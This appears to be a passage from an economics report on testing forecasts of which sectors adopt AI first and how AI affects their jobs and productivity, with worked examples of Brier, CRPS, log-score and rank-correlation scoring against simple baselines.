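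Later researchers lowered the estimated share of jobs at high risk by looking at the tasks individual workers do. Coelli and Borland cite an estimate of 9% for the US from Arntz and colleagues, and the OECD estimates 10% for the US and an average of 14% across countries. But Coelli and Borland think the 9% estimate is low mainly because Arntz and colleagues' data covered only 39 broad groups of occupations, which hides differences within each group.

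The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* followed employment in 21 countries and found that it grew by 6% in high-risk jobs and 18% in low-risk ones. But countries with more jobs at risk in 2012 did not have slower employment growth by 2019. The same could be true of sectors, because a sector can lose jobs in one occupation and add them in another.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), the newest check, covers 70 US occupations from 2019 to 2024. Employment fell by an average of 3% in high-risk occupations and 6% in moderate-risk ones, and rose by 8% in low-risk ones. The averages weight all occupations equally, regardless of size. Employment of fashion and other models, a high-risk occupation, rose by 131%. Without that occupation, the average fall in the high-risk group would be about 6%, the same as in the moderate-risk group.

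Broady and colleagues also compared the occupations by Microsoft's scores for how well its Copilot assistant can help with them. Total employment rose by 4% in the occupations with the highest scores and fell by about 1% in those with the lowest. A forecaster who took high scores to mean job losses would have got the direction wrong, at least up to 2024.

### Exposure and productivity in 59 industries

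For productivity, the broadest test is the one by Pabilonia and colleagues at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, who linked higher Eloundou scores to faster growth in labour productivity from 2021 to 2024, but not clearly to growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Leaving aside changes in workers' skills, the two measures are related as follows:

growth in output per hour = TFP growth + capital's share of costs × growth in capital per hour + purchases' share of costs × growth in purchases per hour

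"Purchases" are materials and services bought from other firms. If capital makes up 30% of an industry's costs, a 10% increase in equipment and software per hour of work raises output per hour by about 3%, even if TFP doesn't change. Output per hour can also rise when a firm hires a contractor to run its call centre, which removes those hours from the firm's own count but adds to its purchases.

Investment seems to explain part of the result. Pabilonia and colleagues found that exposed industries became more capital intensive. They estimate that an industry with half its tasks exposed expanded its information-processing equipment by about 7 percentage points more than one with a fifth exposed. Some of that equipment may be for AI, in which case AI could have raised labour productivity without raising TFP. But firms in these industries already bought a lot of computers and software before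 ChatGPT.

The pandemic could produce the same pattern. If restaurants ran with very few staff in 2021 and had rehired by 2024, their output per hour would fall back, and offices that kept working from home would look better in comparison, even though AI had changed neither. Systems that banks and software firms bought in 2020 might also have started to raise their output per hour in 2022 or 2023.

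Running the same comparison for 2016 to 2019 would help separate these explanations. If exposed industries were already pulling ahead in those years, generative AI can't be the reason. Without that comparison, the result is consistent with the exposure scores but doesn't confirm them.

### Exposure and employment

Researchers have compared predictions with later employment growth, but the results don't clearly show an effect of AI. *Execution and Evaluation* tracks 323 groups of white-collar occupations back to 2012. From 2022 to 2025, employment in occupations that scored 0.3 higher on the Eloundou index grew about 2.7 percentage points a year more slowly. But the gap was already about 1.7 points a year from 2016 to 2019, before ChatGPT, and about 1 point during the pandemic. The gap's increase since the pandemic is statistically significant, but its increase since 2016–2019 is not. Someone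 who looked only at data from 2022 onward could have attributed the whole 2.7 points to AI.

The paper then looks for AI's effect by comparing the same occupation in different sectors. It scores each occupation by how much of its work is "execution", such as drafting a report, rather than "evaluation", such as checking one. If AI is replacing execution, occupations that involve a lot of execution should shrink most in the sectors that use the most AI.

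When the paper measured AI use by the share of firms using it in 2017, execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly from 2022 to 2025 in sectors that used more AI. In a sector one standard deviation higher in AI use, an occupation one standard deviation heavier in execution grew 0.5% a year more slowly than it did elsewhere (p = 0.011). But the estimate for 2016 to 2019 was about as large, though not statistically significant, and the estimate for 2019 to 2025 was close to zero. Sectors with more AI users also had more cloud computing and specialised software, and when the paper accounted for both, the estimated effect of AI changed sign. The paper also found no effect across 198 narrower industries.

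Results from the previous wave of AI were similar. In *AI and Jobs: Evidence from Online Vacancies*, Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2021) studied nearly all US online job advertisements from 2010 to 2018. They used three separate indices to score each workplace's exposure to AI, based on the occupations it was hiring for in 2010–12. On the Felten index, workplaces that were one standard deviation more exposed (roughly the difference between finance and mining) posted 15% more vacancies for AI specialists. The link was also robust on a second index, but much less so on the third.

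More exposed workplaces also cut back on other hiring. But Acemoglu and colleagues found no link between exposure and employment across whole industries or occupations. They conclude that AI was still too small, relative to the US labour market, to affect the totals. They also left out the information and professional services sectors because firms there mostly supplied AI. The study therefore can't be used to test forecasts about these two sectors, which are among those that lead most rankings today.

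Their model shows why exposure alone can't predict employment. For one workplace, the change in jobs other than AI specialists is roughly:

change in employment = exposure × (−1 + (response of sales − 1) × cost saving)

The response of sales is the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in costs. Suppose AI takes over 10% of a workplace's tasks and does them 30% more cheaply. Employment falls by 7% if the response of sales is 2, but rises by 2% if it is 5. A single workplace can have a large response because it takes customers from its rivals. A whole sector has fewer outside rivals, so its response will usually be smaller.

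Studies of the years since ChatGPT find the clearest effects among young workers rather than in particular sectors. *Execution and Evaluation* cites payroll data showing that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in exposed occupations relative to others. It also cites Lambert and Schindler, who found that the apparent effect of AI on hiring shrank sharply once they accounted for remote work. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that effects on employment in Denmark were below 1%.

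There is less evidence by sector. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* compares job advertisements before and after ChatGPT. Of the fall in exposure that it could trace to observable features of jobs, about 90% came from a change in occupations and much less from the employer's industry. Firms' own reports also suggest that sectors differed little, with only the information sector standing out. According to Tabarrok, 2.6% of firms using AI in the winter of 2023–24 said they had cut employment and 2.8% said they had increased it. Two years later the figures were 2.0% and 2.3%, even though several times as many firms were using AI.

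### The order in which sectors adopt AI

The order in which sectors adopt AI has been much easier to predict. Sectors' rates of AI use in 2017 have a correlation of 0.89 with their rates in 2025–26. The 2017 rates ranged from 1.5% in agriculture to 7.1% in information, so even small differences between sectors were useful for predicting later use.

This success depends on the measure. *Execution and Evaluation* also ranks sectors by the share of workers employed at AI-using firms in 2017. That ranking has a correlation of only 0.32 with the share of firms using AI in 2025–26, because a few very large companies in retail, transportation and manufacturing dominated the 2017 figures. Many of them were probably using robots, since the same measure has a correlation of 0.79 with robot use.

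Predictions are also less accurate when they compare industries within a sector. For individual industries, the paper used the share of workers in AI-specialist jobs in 2016 as a sign of early adoption. This share had a correlation of 0.57 with AI use in 2025–26 across 45 industries, but only 0.21 among industries within the same sector. Early adoption is therefore a poor guide to whether insurers will overtake banks, though it is a good guide to whether finance will stay ahead of construction.

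Exposure indices also have trouble beating a persistence forecast, which assumes that sectors keep their earlier ranking. AI use in 2026 broadly fits the Eloundou ratings from 2023, but information already ranked first and agriculture last in the 2017 survey. To show that an index improves on persistence, a researcher would have to find sectors that moved up or down the ranking after 2017 and check whether the index had ranked them correctly.

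### Firms' plans for the next six months

Anyone can check firms' six-month plans in BTOS against what they later report. The table compares the plans Goldschlag gives for November 2025 with the rates from Allen and LendingTree.

| Sector | Expected gain over six months | AI use, end of 2025 | AI use, early May 2026 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 5 to 6 points | 12% | 16.4% | About 4 points |
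| Wholesale trade | 5 to 6 points | 13% | 17.7% | About 5 points |
| Professional services | About 3 points | 33% | 37.0% | About 4 points |
| Finance and insurance | About 3 points | 30% | 33.9% | About 4 points |

The plans were roughly right about the size of the increase. With 5.5 as the midpoint for the first two sectors, they were off by about 1 point on average, compared with more than 4 for a forecast of no change.

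The differences between sectors' expected gains didn't improve the predictions, however. The average expected gain across the four sectors was about 4.3 points. A forecaster who had applied that figure to every sector would have missed by less than half a point on average, a smaller error than from using each sector's own figure. With only four sectors, and standard errors of 1 to 3 points in each survey, this could easily be luck, but it is still a reason to shrink a sector's expected gain toward the average before using it.

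In May 2026, about 42% of businesses in the information sector expected to use AI within six months. The rate had already reached 43.7% in July, so that forecast looks too low. In finance, 39% expected to use it, and the July rate was 36.0%. Each figure comes from a single survey, so the average of six surveys in the autumn would be a fairer test. The comparisons also don't show whether the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did, because new users could have replaced firms that changed their minds.

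### Forecasts of AI progress

People who forecast AI for a living or in tournaments have a longer public record, but their forecasts cover what AI can do and how much it earns. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked survey forecasts of AI's scores on several tests. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the best model reached 40.7%. On simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. On Cybench, which tests hacking skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

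Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) covers 18 months of forecasts and finds that most people expected too little. The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) missed by the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July.

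These results matter for the dates in a sector forecast. If a forecaster assumes that agents that can handle insurance claims will arrive in 2029 and they arrive in 2027, the forecast for finance may be two years late. The order of sectors could still be right, since better AI might move every sector's date earlier. Revenue figures also don't show which sectors are paying.

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, and could use this survey, called LEAP, to ask about sectors directly. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes the February 2026 round, which asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. There seem to be no graded forecasts yet, from LEAP or the forecasting site Metaculus, of which sectors will adopt AI or gain from it first.

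### Which methods have passed a real test

In a real test, someone commits to a prediction before the outcome is known, gives it a date, and compares it with a simple alternative. Few checks so far meet all three conditions.

| Method | Hardest test so far | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking sectors by past AI use | 2017 ranking against 2025–26 use | Passed for broad sectors, but weak within them |
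| Firms' six-month plans | Plans from November 2025 against use in May 2026 | Right about the average gain, no help with differences between sectors |
| Exposure as a guide to adoption | AI hiring by US workplaces, 2010–18 | Two of three indices did well |
| Exposure as a guide to productivity | 59 US industries, 2021–24 | Linked to labour productivity, unclear for TFP |
| Exposure as a guide to jobs | White-collar occupations since 2012 | Most of the gap predates ChatGPT |
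| Records of chatbot use | None by sector | – |
| Trial results scaled up to a sector | None | – |
| S-curves for AI adoption | None that has reached its date | – |

Most of the tests in the table are hindcasts, in which a researcher applies a method to years that have already passed. The indices that Acemoglu and colleagues used, for example, date from 2018 to 2020, so nobody could have used them to forecast hiring in 2012. Hindcasts also let researchers choose a version of the method after seeing which one works. *Execution and Evaluation* discloses that its main measure of AI use was going to be the employment-weighted one, which showed no effect in any period. The researchers switched to the share of firms after checking which measure better predicted later adoption, but by then they knew the employment results for both.

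Usage-based indices are too new for a long test, since Anthropic's records begin in December 2024, and their agreement with official job-growth projections doesn't count as a test. Researchers have used trials to measure gains in many tasks, but apparently nobody has used the results to publish a dated forecast for a sector and then checked it.

In early 2027, Baslandze and colleagues can ask executives whether AI raised revenue per worker in 2026 as much as they had expected. This would test whether executives can predict their own later estimates, which is easier than predicting measured productivity, but the executives did commit in advance to a number, a year and a ranking of sectors.

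## Scoring a sector forecast

A forecaster who wants a real test has to decide how to grade the forecast before anyone knows the outcome. Otherwise, the forecaster can easily pick a date, a survey or a version of an index afterwards that makes the forecast look right.

### Rules to settle in advance

A forecaster can take these steps in order:

1. Fix the outcome and the data source, including the question wording, the weighting and the sector list.
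2. Freeze the forecast by publishing or depositing a dated copy. The copy should record the version of every index behind it: the O\*NET release, the weight d on software-dependent tasks, and the AI model that rated the tasks.
3. Set the date, and state whether the first published figure or a later revision counts.
4. Choose the score.
5. Name the baseline forecasts and freeze their predictions too.
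6. State what happens if the data source changes, and who decides.

Freezing the index matters because a small change in d can reverse the order of two sectors, so anyone who can choose d later can choose which sector ranks higher. Source data can also change, so Murugan and colleagues released the exact tables behind their country scores in case the ILO and the World Bank revise the originals.

*The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that is a useful model for scoring sector forecasts because it also graded forecasts of relative rank. Teams gave the probability that each of 100 stocks and funds would land in the top fifth by return, the next fifth, and so on. There were 12 four-week rounds, and forecasts were due the Sunday before each began. The organisers had a rule for ties, and if a team sent nothing new, they reused its last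 forecast. They reused forecasts often, and only 28% of those in the final round were new.

In November 2025, a broader survey question pushed the national BTOS rate above 15% almost at once. A forecaster who had given a rate that high a 5% chance for the year would have looked badly wrong, so a rule for reworded questions would have mattered. The simplest rule is to void forecasts of rates and dates if the scope of the question changes. Forecasts of how sectors rank can usually stand, because every sector gets the new question, but sectors that use AI mainly outside production may still move up.

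### Scoring an order

Spearman's rank correlation, which was 0.63 between exposure and firms' AI use in the May 2026 data, is the usual score for a predicted order. Kendall's rank correlation is easier to interpret because it counts pairs of sectors:

Kendall's correlation = (pairs in the predicted order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

The 17 sectors in that comparison form 136 pairs. The exposure scores ordered 98 of them (72%) correctly and 37 incorrectly, and one pair was tied on use. Kendall's correlation is therefore (98 − 37)/136, or 0.45.

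An even simpler score counts how many of the top five sectors the forecaster named. The exposure ranking's top five included four of them: finance, professional services, information and education. A random list would include about 1.5 on average, and four or more only 1% of the time. But the count ignores near misses. The missing sector, real estate, ranked seventh on exposure, and the score would have been the same if it had ranked last.

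None of these measures is a proper scoring rule, because they score a ranking rather than a probability. If one forecaster is 51% sure that finance will rank above health care and another is 99% sure, they submit the same ranking and get the same score.

Scoring by rank correlation can reward forecasters for submitting an order other than the one they think most likely. Suppose a forecaster believes that sectors A, B and C have a 40% chance of finishing in the order A, B, C, a 30% chance of B, C, A, and a 30% chance of C, B, A. Submitting the most likely order gives an expected Spearman correlation of −0.05. Submitting B, C, A gives 0.25, because that order is also close to C, B, A.

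### Scoring a probability

The Brier score grades the probability of a yes-or-no event:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster might give a probability of 0.8 that finance will pass 50% employment-weighted AI use before health care does. That forecast scores (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, if it happens and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, if it doesn't. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

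That question still needs settlement rules. The regular BTOS sector rates count every firm equally, so the forecaster has to name a source for employment-weighted rates. The forecast also has to cover cases where neither sector passes 50% by the deadline or both pass it in the same release.

Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. It is strictly proper if any other answer does worse. For a forecaster who believes 0.8, the expected Brier score is:

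stating 0.8: 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

stating 0.6: 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.20

stating 1.0: 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.20

Without the square, the rule would no longer be proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.8 would have an expected error of 0.32 for stating 0.8 but only 0.20 for stating 1.0, and so would do best by claiming certainty.

Marking each probability as right or wrong, depending on which side of 0.5 it falls, is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that such a score can't separate two forecasts on the same side of the threshold. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.55 can't expect a better score by reporting a different number, but would get the same score by reporting 0.95.

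### Scoring a rate or a date

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) grades a forecast that spreads probability over many possible values. For each threshold, it takes the forecast probability that the result will be at or below it and calculates a Brier score. It then adds these up over all thresholds:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability of a result no higher than x, y is the actual result, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is no higher than x and 0 otherwise.

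Suppose a forecaster gives finance a 25% chance of an adoption rate of 40%, a 50% chance of 45% and a 25% chance of 50%. The actual rate is 47%. The calculation has three parts:

from 40 to 45: (0.25 − 0)² × 5 = 0.3125

from 45 to 47: (0.75 − 0)² × 2 = 1.125

from 47 to 50: (0.75 − 1)² × 3 = 0.1875

The score is 1.625 percentage points. A forecaster who had forecast only the single figure 45% would have scored 2 percentage points, because the CRPS of a single-number forecast is the size of its error.

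A forecaster can predict timing by giving the probability that a sector will have passed the threshold by the end of each year, which avoids setting a date for something that may never happen. Suppose the probabilities are 0 for 2027, 0.4 for 2028 and 0.7 for 2029, and the sector passes the threshold in mid-2029. The yearly Brier scores are 0, 0.16 and 0.09, which add up to 0.25.

M6 used a similar score for ranks. Giving each of the five groups a probability of 20% scored 0.16. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024), which describes one team's entry, notes that giving 100% to a group picked at random would score 0.32 on average. Assigning probabilities to rank groups also suits a sector forecaster who expects health care to finish in the middle but can't say exactly where.

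### Scoring a probability for every order

There are more than 350 trillion ways to rank seventeen sectors, so nobody can give each ranking a separate probability. The Plackett–Luce model calculates all these probabilities from one number per sector, called its strength. It fills the ranking from the top, and a sector's chance of taking the next place is its strength divided by the total strength of the sectors not yet placed. *Analyzing and Forecasting Success in the Men's Ice Hockey World (Junior) Championships* (2024) uses the model to forecast tournament rankings.

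Suppose the information sector has a strength of 5, finance 3 and health care 2. The probability that they finish in that order is 5/10 × 3/5, or 0.30. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual order, and a lower score is better.

| Actual order | Probability | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Information, finance, health care | 5/10 × 3/5 = 0.300 | 1.20 |
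| Finance, information, health care | 3/10 × 5/7 = 0.214 | 1.54 |
| Information, health care, finance | 5/10 × 2/5 = 0.200 | 1.61 |
| Health care, information, finance | 2/10 × 5/8 = 0.125 | 2.08 |
| Finance, health care, information | 3/10 × 2/7 = 0.086 | 2.46 |
| Health care, finance, information | 2/10 × 3/8 = 0.075 | 2.59 |

Treating all six orders as equally likely would score 1.79 whichever order occurred. The forecaster does better than that if any of the top three orders occurs.

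The model can also handle missing data. *Joint Progression Modeling (JPM)* (2025) applies it to partial rankings to study the order in which diseases progress. If the Census Bureau published no rate for one sector, the forecaster could drop that sector and keep the other strengths. But with only one number per sector, the forecaster can't express a belief that finance and professional services will rise or fall together.

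### Choosing between the scores

| Score | What the forecaster submits | Proper scoring rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman or Kendall correlation | An order | No |
| Number of the top five named | A list of five | No |
| Right or wrong at 0.5 | A probability | Yes, but not strictly |
| Brier score | A probability | Strictly |
| CRPS | Probabilities for a range of values | Strictly |
| Log score | Probabilities for all outcomes | Strictly |

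Even strictly proper scores can disagree about which of two imperfect forecasters is better, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that more data won't always resolve this. Suppose two forecasters answer ten questions and the expected event happens in nine. One gives 0.99 every time and the other 0.75. The first has the better Brier score (0.098 against 0.113), but the second has the better log score (0.40 against 0.47), because the log score penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily. An investor who could be ruined by such a mistake should prefer the log score. For most sector forecasts, the Brier score is easier to explain, and rank correlation is still a useful summary to report with it.

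### Baselines

A score means little until someone compares it with what a simple forecast would have scored. The usual comparison is a skill score:

skill = 1 − (forecaster's score / baseline's score)

A forecaster who averages 0.12 when the baseline averages 0.16 has a skill of 0.25. Zero means no improvement, and a negative number means the baseline was better. In M6, only 38 of the 163 teams that entered from the start beat the forecast of equal probabilities, which scored 0.16. The best team scored 0.1565, a skill of about 0.02. Share prices are much harder to predict than AI adoption, but the result shows why forecasters should be compared with a baseline and not just with each other.

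Of the three baselines that suit a sector forecast, the most demanding is probably persistence, which assumes that the present order will continue. For a fair comparison, it should give probabilities too. Suppose changes in the gap between two sectors over the forecast period follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A sector that leads by 6 points then has an 84% chance of still leading at the end, and one that leads by 1 point has a 57% chance.

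Another baseline ranks sectors by the share of their workers who do office work. Murugan and colleagues show that a similar baseline is hard to beat when comparing countries. Exposure alone explained 77% of the variation between countries in Claude use, 81% in ChatGPT rankings and 61% in Microsoft's measure of AI use. After they accounted for income and the white-collar share of workers, exposure explained at most another 0.1 percentage points. The definition of office work also needs to be set in advance. Counting sales jobs as white-collar increased the variation in exposure explained by the white-collar share from 91% to 96%, and in a sector ranking it would move retail trade up.

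The last baseline ranks sectors by how digital they already were. *Execution and Evaluation* found that sectors' AI use in 2017 correlated at 0.92 with their use of cloud computing and at 0.90 with their use of specialised software, so a forecaster with either of those measures could have ranked sectors almost as well as one with data on AI use.

An exposure index that can't improve on these baselines, either alone or combined with them, adds nothing to a forecast of order, because older and cheaper data would predict the order just as well. The index may still explain why the order looks as it does. An index that loses to persistence by itself could improve the forecast when combined with it, if the two make different mistakes. The full test therefore compares persistence plus the index with persistence alone.

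Whether the index or persistence is better depends only on the pairs of sectors they rank differently. With the job-advertisement scores, manufacturing and health care are one such pair.

For forecasts of adoption rates up to six months ahead, firms' own plans are a good extra baseline. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that adoption reached the expected level by the end of June.

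### How little 20 sectors can show

If a forecast had no connection with the outcome, its Spearman correlation would still vary by chance around zero, with a standard error of:

1/√(n − 1) = 1/√19 = 0.23

for 20 sectors. A correlation therefore has to exceed about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is enough to distinguish a good forecast from a random one, but not from a good baseline. If a new index scored 0.89 and persistence 0.80, the difference would be less than one standard error, assuming that their errors were unrelated.

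Forecast errors are also correlated across sectors, which reduces the evidence further. A better AI model could raise adoption in every office-based sector at once, and a forecaster who didn't expect it would be wrong about all of them. If the errors for any two sectors have a correlation of 0.2, the average error over 20 sectors is about as informative as an average over four sectors with uncorrelated errors (20/(1 + 19 × 0.2) = 4.2).

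A third problem is that survey error can put sectors with adjacent ranks in the wrong order. *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) notes that this risk is greatest where the true values are close together. *csranks* (2024), which presents software for calculating the uncertainty of ranks, gives an example from school tests in which the UK ranked 13th in mathematics, but the 95% range for its true rank ran from 7th to 23rd.

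Sampling error can also put sectors in the wrong order in BTOS. Suppose one sector is truly 2 points ahead of another and each rate has a standard error of 2 points. A single survey will put them in the wrong order 24% of the time. An average of six surveys will do so about 4% of the time, so a forecaster should use the average to settle close questions.

### Getting more evidence

Dividing sectors into finer industries is the quickest way to enlarge the sample. With 45 industries, the standard error of a zero correlation falls to 0.15. A persistence forecast should also be easier to beat, because early AI use was a poor guide to later use among industries within the same sector. But each industry has fewer survey respondents, and industries such as banking and insurance may move together.

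Scoring a sector forecast against data from several countries would help if the surveys matched. The four-country executive survey by Yotzov and colleagues could provide this test if they published comparable sector figures for each country. The countries would not be fully independent tests, because firms in all four can buy the same AI models.

Scoring forecasts on several dates can separate skill from luck. In the M6 forecasting competition, only three teams beat the benchmark in all 12 rounds. But the dates have to be far enough apart. The order of sectors hardly changes in two weeks, so 26 BTOS releases in a year amount to far fewer than 26 separate tests. Yearly forecasts, each fixed before the previous one's outcome is known, would be slower but more convincing.

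Forecasters can also ask about pairs of sectors. Twenty sectors form 190 pairs but provide only 20 sectors' worth of evidence, so it is better to choose a few pairs carefully. If finance has a 97% chance of staying ahead of health care under the persistence baseline and does stay ahead, a forecast can improve on the baseline's Brier score by at most 0.0009. For a pair with a baseline probability of 57%, the improvement can be up to 0.18 if the leader stays ahead, and more if it doesn't.

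### Forecasts that change behaviour

A prominent forecast can affect the outcome it predicts. If a government announces that insurers will adopt AI first, software companies may build products for insurers. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that such effects made economic forecasting impossible.

Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon argued in 1954 that a public forecast can be correct even if it changes the outcome. Suppose a sector's adoption rate will be 24% plus a fifth of the rate the government predicts. A forecast of 25% would lead to 29% adoption and be wrong, but a forecast of 30% would be correct. Their argument requires the outcome to respond smoothly to the forecast.

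When a forecast triggers a response at a set threshold, every possible forecast can turn out wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a Covid-19 example that also works for jobs. Suppose a regulator will restrict AI in call centres if a forecast puts the chance of large job losses above 50%, and suppose the losses are certain without the restriction and impossible with it. A forecast above 50% then prevents the losses, and a forecast of 50% or less allows them, so no probability is correct.

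When a forecast influences the outcome, a proper scoring rule may not encourage the correct forecast, even if one exists. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models a forecast that pulls the true probability toward itself. Suppose a sector has a 0.6 chance of passing 50% adoption if no forecast is published, and publishing one moves that chance halfway to the published number. Publishing 0.6 leaves the chance at 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. Publishing 1.0 raises it to 0.8, with an expected score of 0.20. Lower Brier scores are better, so the forecaster benefits from exaggerating.

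Few sector forecasts have that much influence. A forecaster whose work might have it can keep the forecast sealed until the date has passed, or predict only a few months ahead, so that firms have little time to react.

### Conditional forecasts about laws

A conditional forecast gives a separate probability of the outcome for each thing that might happen first. In the call-centre example, the correct forecast is a 100% chance of job losses without the restriction and 0% with it, and publishing both numbers doesn't make either wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that this works when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the condition, which here is the regulator's decision.

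Conditional forecasts suit laws whose timing is uncertain. A forecaster could give one probability that half of European lenders will use AI for credit decisions by the end of 2028 if the EU's high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027 as planned, and another if the EU postpones them again. Only the forecast whose condition comes true gets a score. The probability of a postponement should be forecast and scored separately.

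The difference between two conditional forecasts may not be the law's effect. If the EU is more likely to postpone the duties when lenders are struggling to comply, adoption could be lower after a postponement even if the postponement itself raised it.

Ordinary proper scores can also create bad incentives if the forecaster can influence the decision. Suppose an outcome is 95% likely if a law passes and 50% likely if it doesn't. An honest forecaster expects a better Brier score if the law passes (about 0.05 rather than 0.25), and so has a reason to help it pass. Among other solutions, Boeken and colleagues propose scoring the estimated distance between the forecast and the true probability, which removes the advantage of a predictable outcome. For a yes-or-no event, estimating the squared distance without bias requires at least two independent outcomes under the same conditions, which a single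 national law doesn't provide. For most sector forecasts, it is more practical to choose forecasters who can't affect the decision.

### A completed forecast sheet

The sheet below shows how the parts fit together. **All the probabilities, baseline figures and outcomes are invented.**

| Rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks |
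| Source | BTOS, firm-weighted, 2017 NAICS, first published figures |
| Date | Average of the last six surveys whose reference periods end in 2027 |
| Frozen on | 5 December 2026 |
| Baseline | Persistence, with no change in rates |
| Ties | Each sector counts as half ahead (outcome 0.5) |
| Rewording | If the question's scope changes, void the rate forecast and keep the others |
| NAICS change | Void any question about a sector whose definition changes |

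The forecaster answers four yes-or-no questions, one of which has a separate answer for each of two legal conditions.

| Question | Forecast | Baseline | Invented outcome | Forecast's Brier score | Baseline's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is information ahead of finance? | 0.75 | 0.80 | Yes | 0.0625 | 0.0400 |
| Is manufacturing ahead of wholesale trade? | 0.60 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.1600 | 0.3600 |
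| Is health care at or above the national rate? | 0.45 | 0.60 | No | 0.2025 | 0.3600 |
| Is finance ahead of health care, if Congress restricts AI in lending by June 2027? | 0.70 | 0.95 | No such law | Void | Void |
| Is finance ahead of health care, if Congress does not? | 0.90 | 0.95 | Yes | 0.0100 | 0.0025 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.109** | **0.191** |

The skill score is 1 − 0.109/0.191, or 0.43.

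For finance, the forecaster assigns probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 to adoption rates of 40%, 45% and 50%. The baseline assigns the same probabilities to rates of 33%, 37% and 41%. The invented outcome is 40%, so the forecaster's CRPS is 3.1 points and the baseline's is 2.0. The forecaster expected adoption to rise faster than it did.

The forecaster also predicts the order information, professional services, finance, health care, manufacturing, wholesale trade. The baseline ranks the sectors the same way, except that it swaps the last two. In the invented outcome, professional services finishes ahead of information, and the rest of the forecaster's order is right. The forecaster therefore gets one of the 15 pairs of sectors wrong and the baseline gets two wrong, so their Kendall correlations with the outcome are 0.87 and 0.73 respectively.

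The forecaster beats the baseline on the yes-or-no questions and the order but loses on the rate. Much of the forecaster's apparent skill depends on manufacturing and wholesale trade, which were only 1.3 points apart in May 2026. If wholesale trade had stayed ahead, the baseline would have won, with an average Brier score of 0.141 compared with 0.159 for the forecaster.
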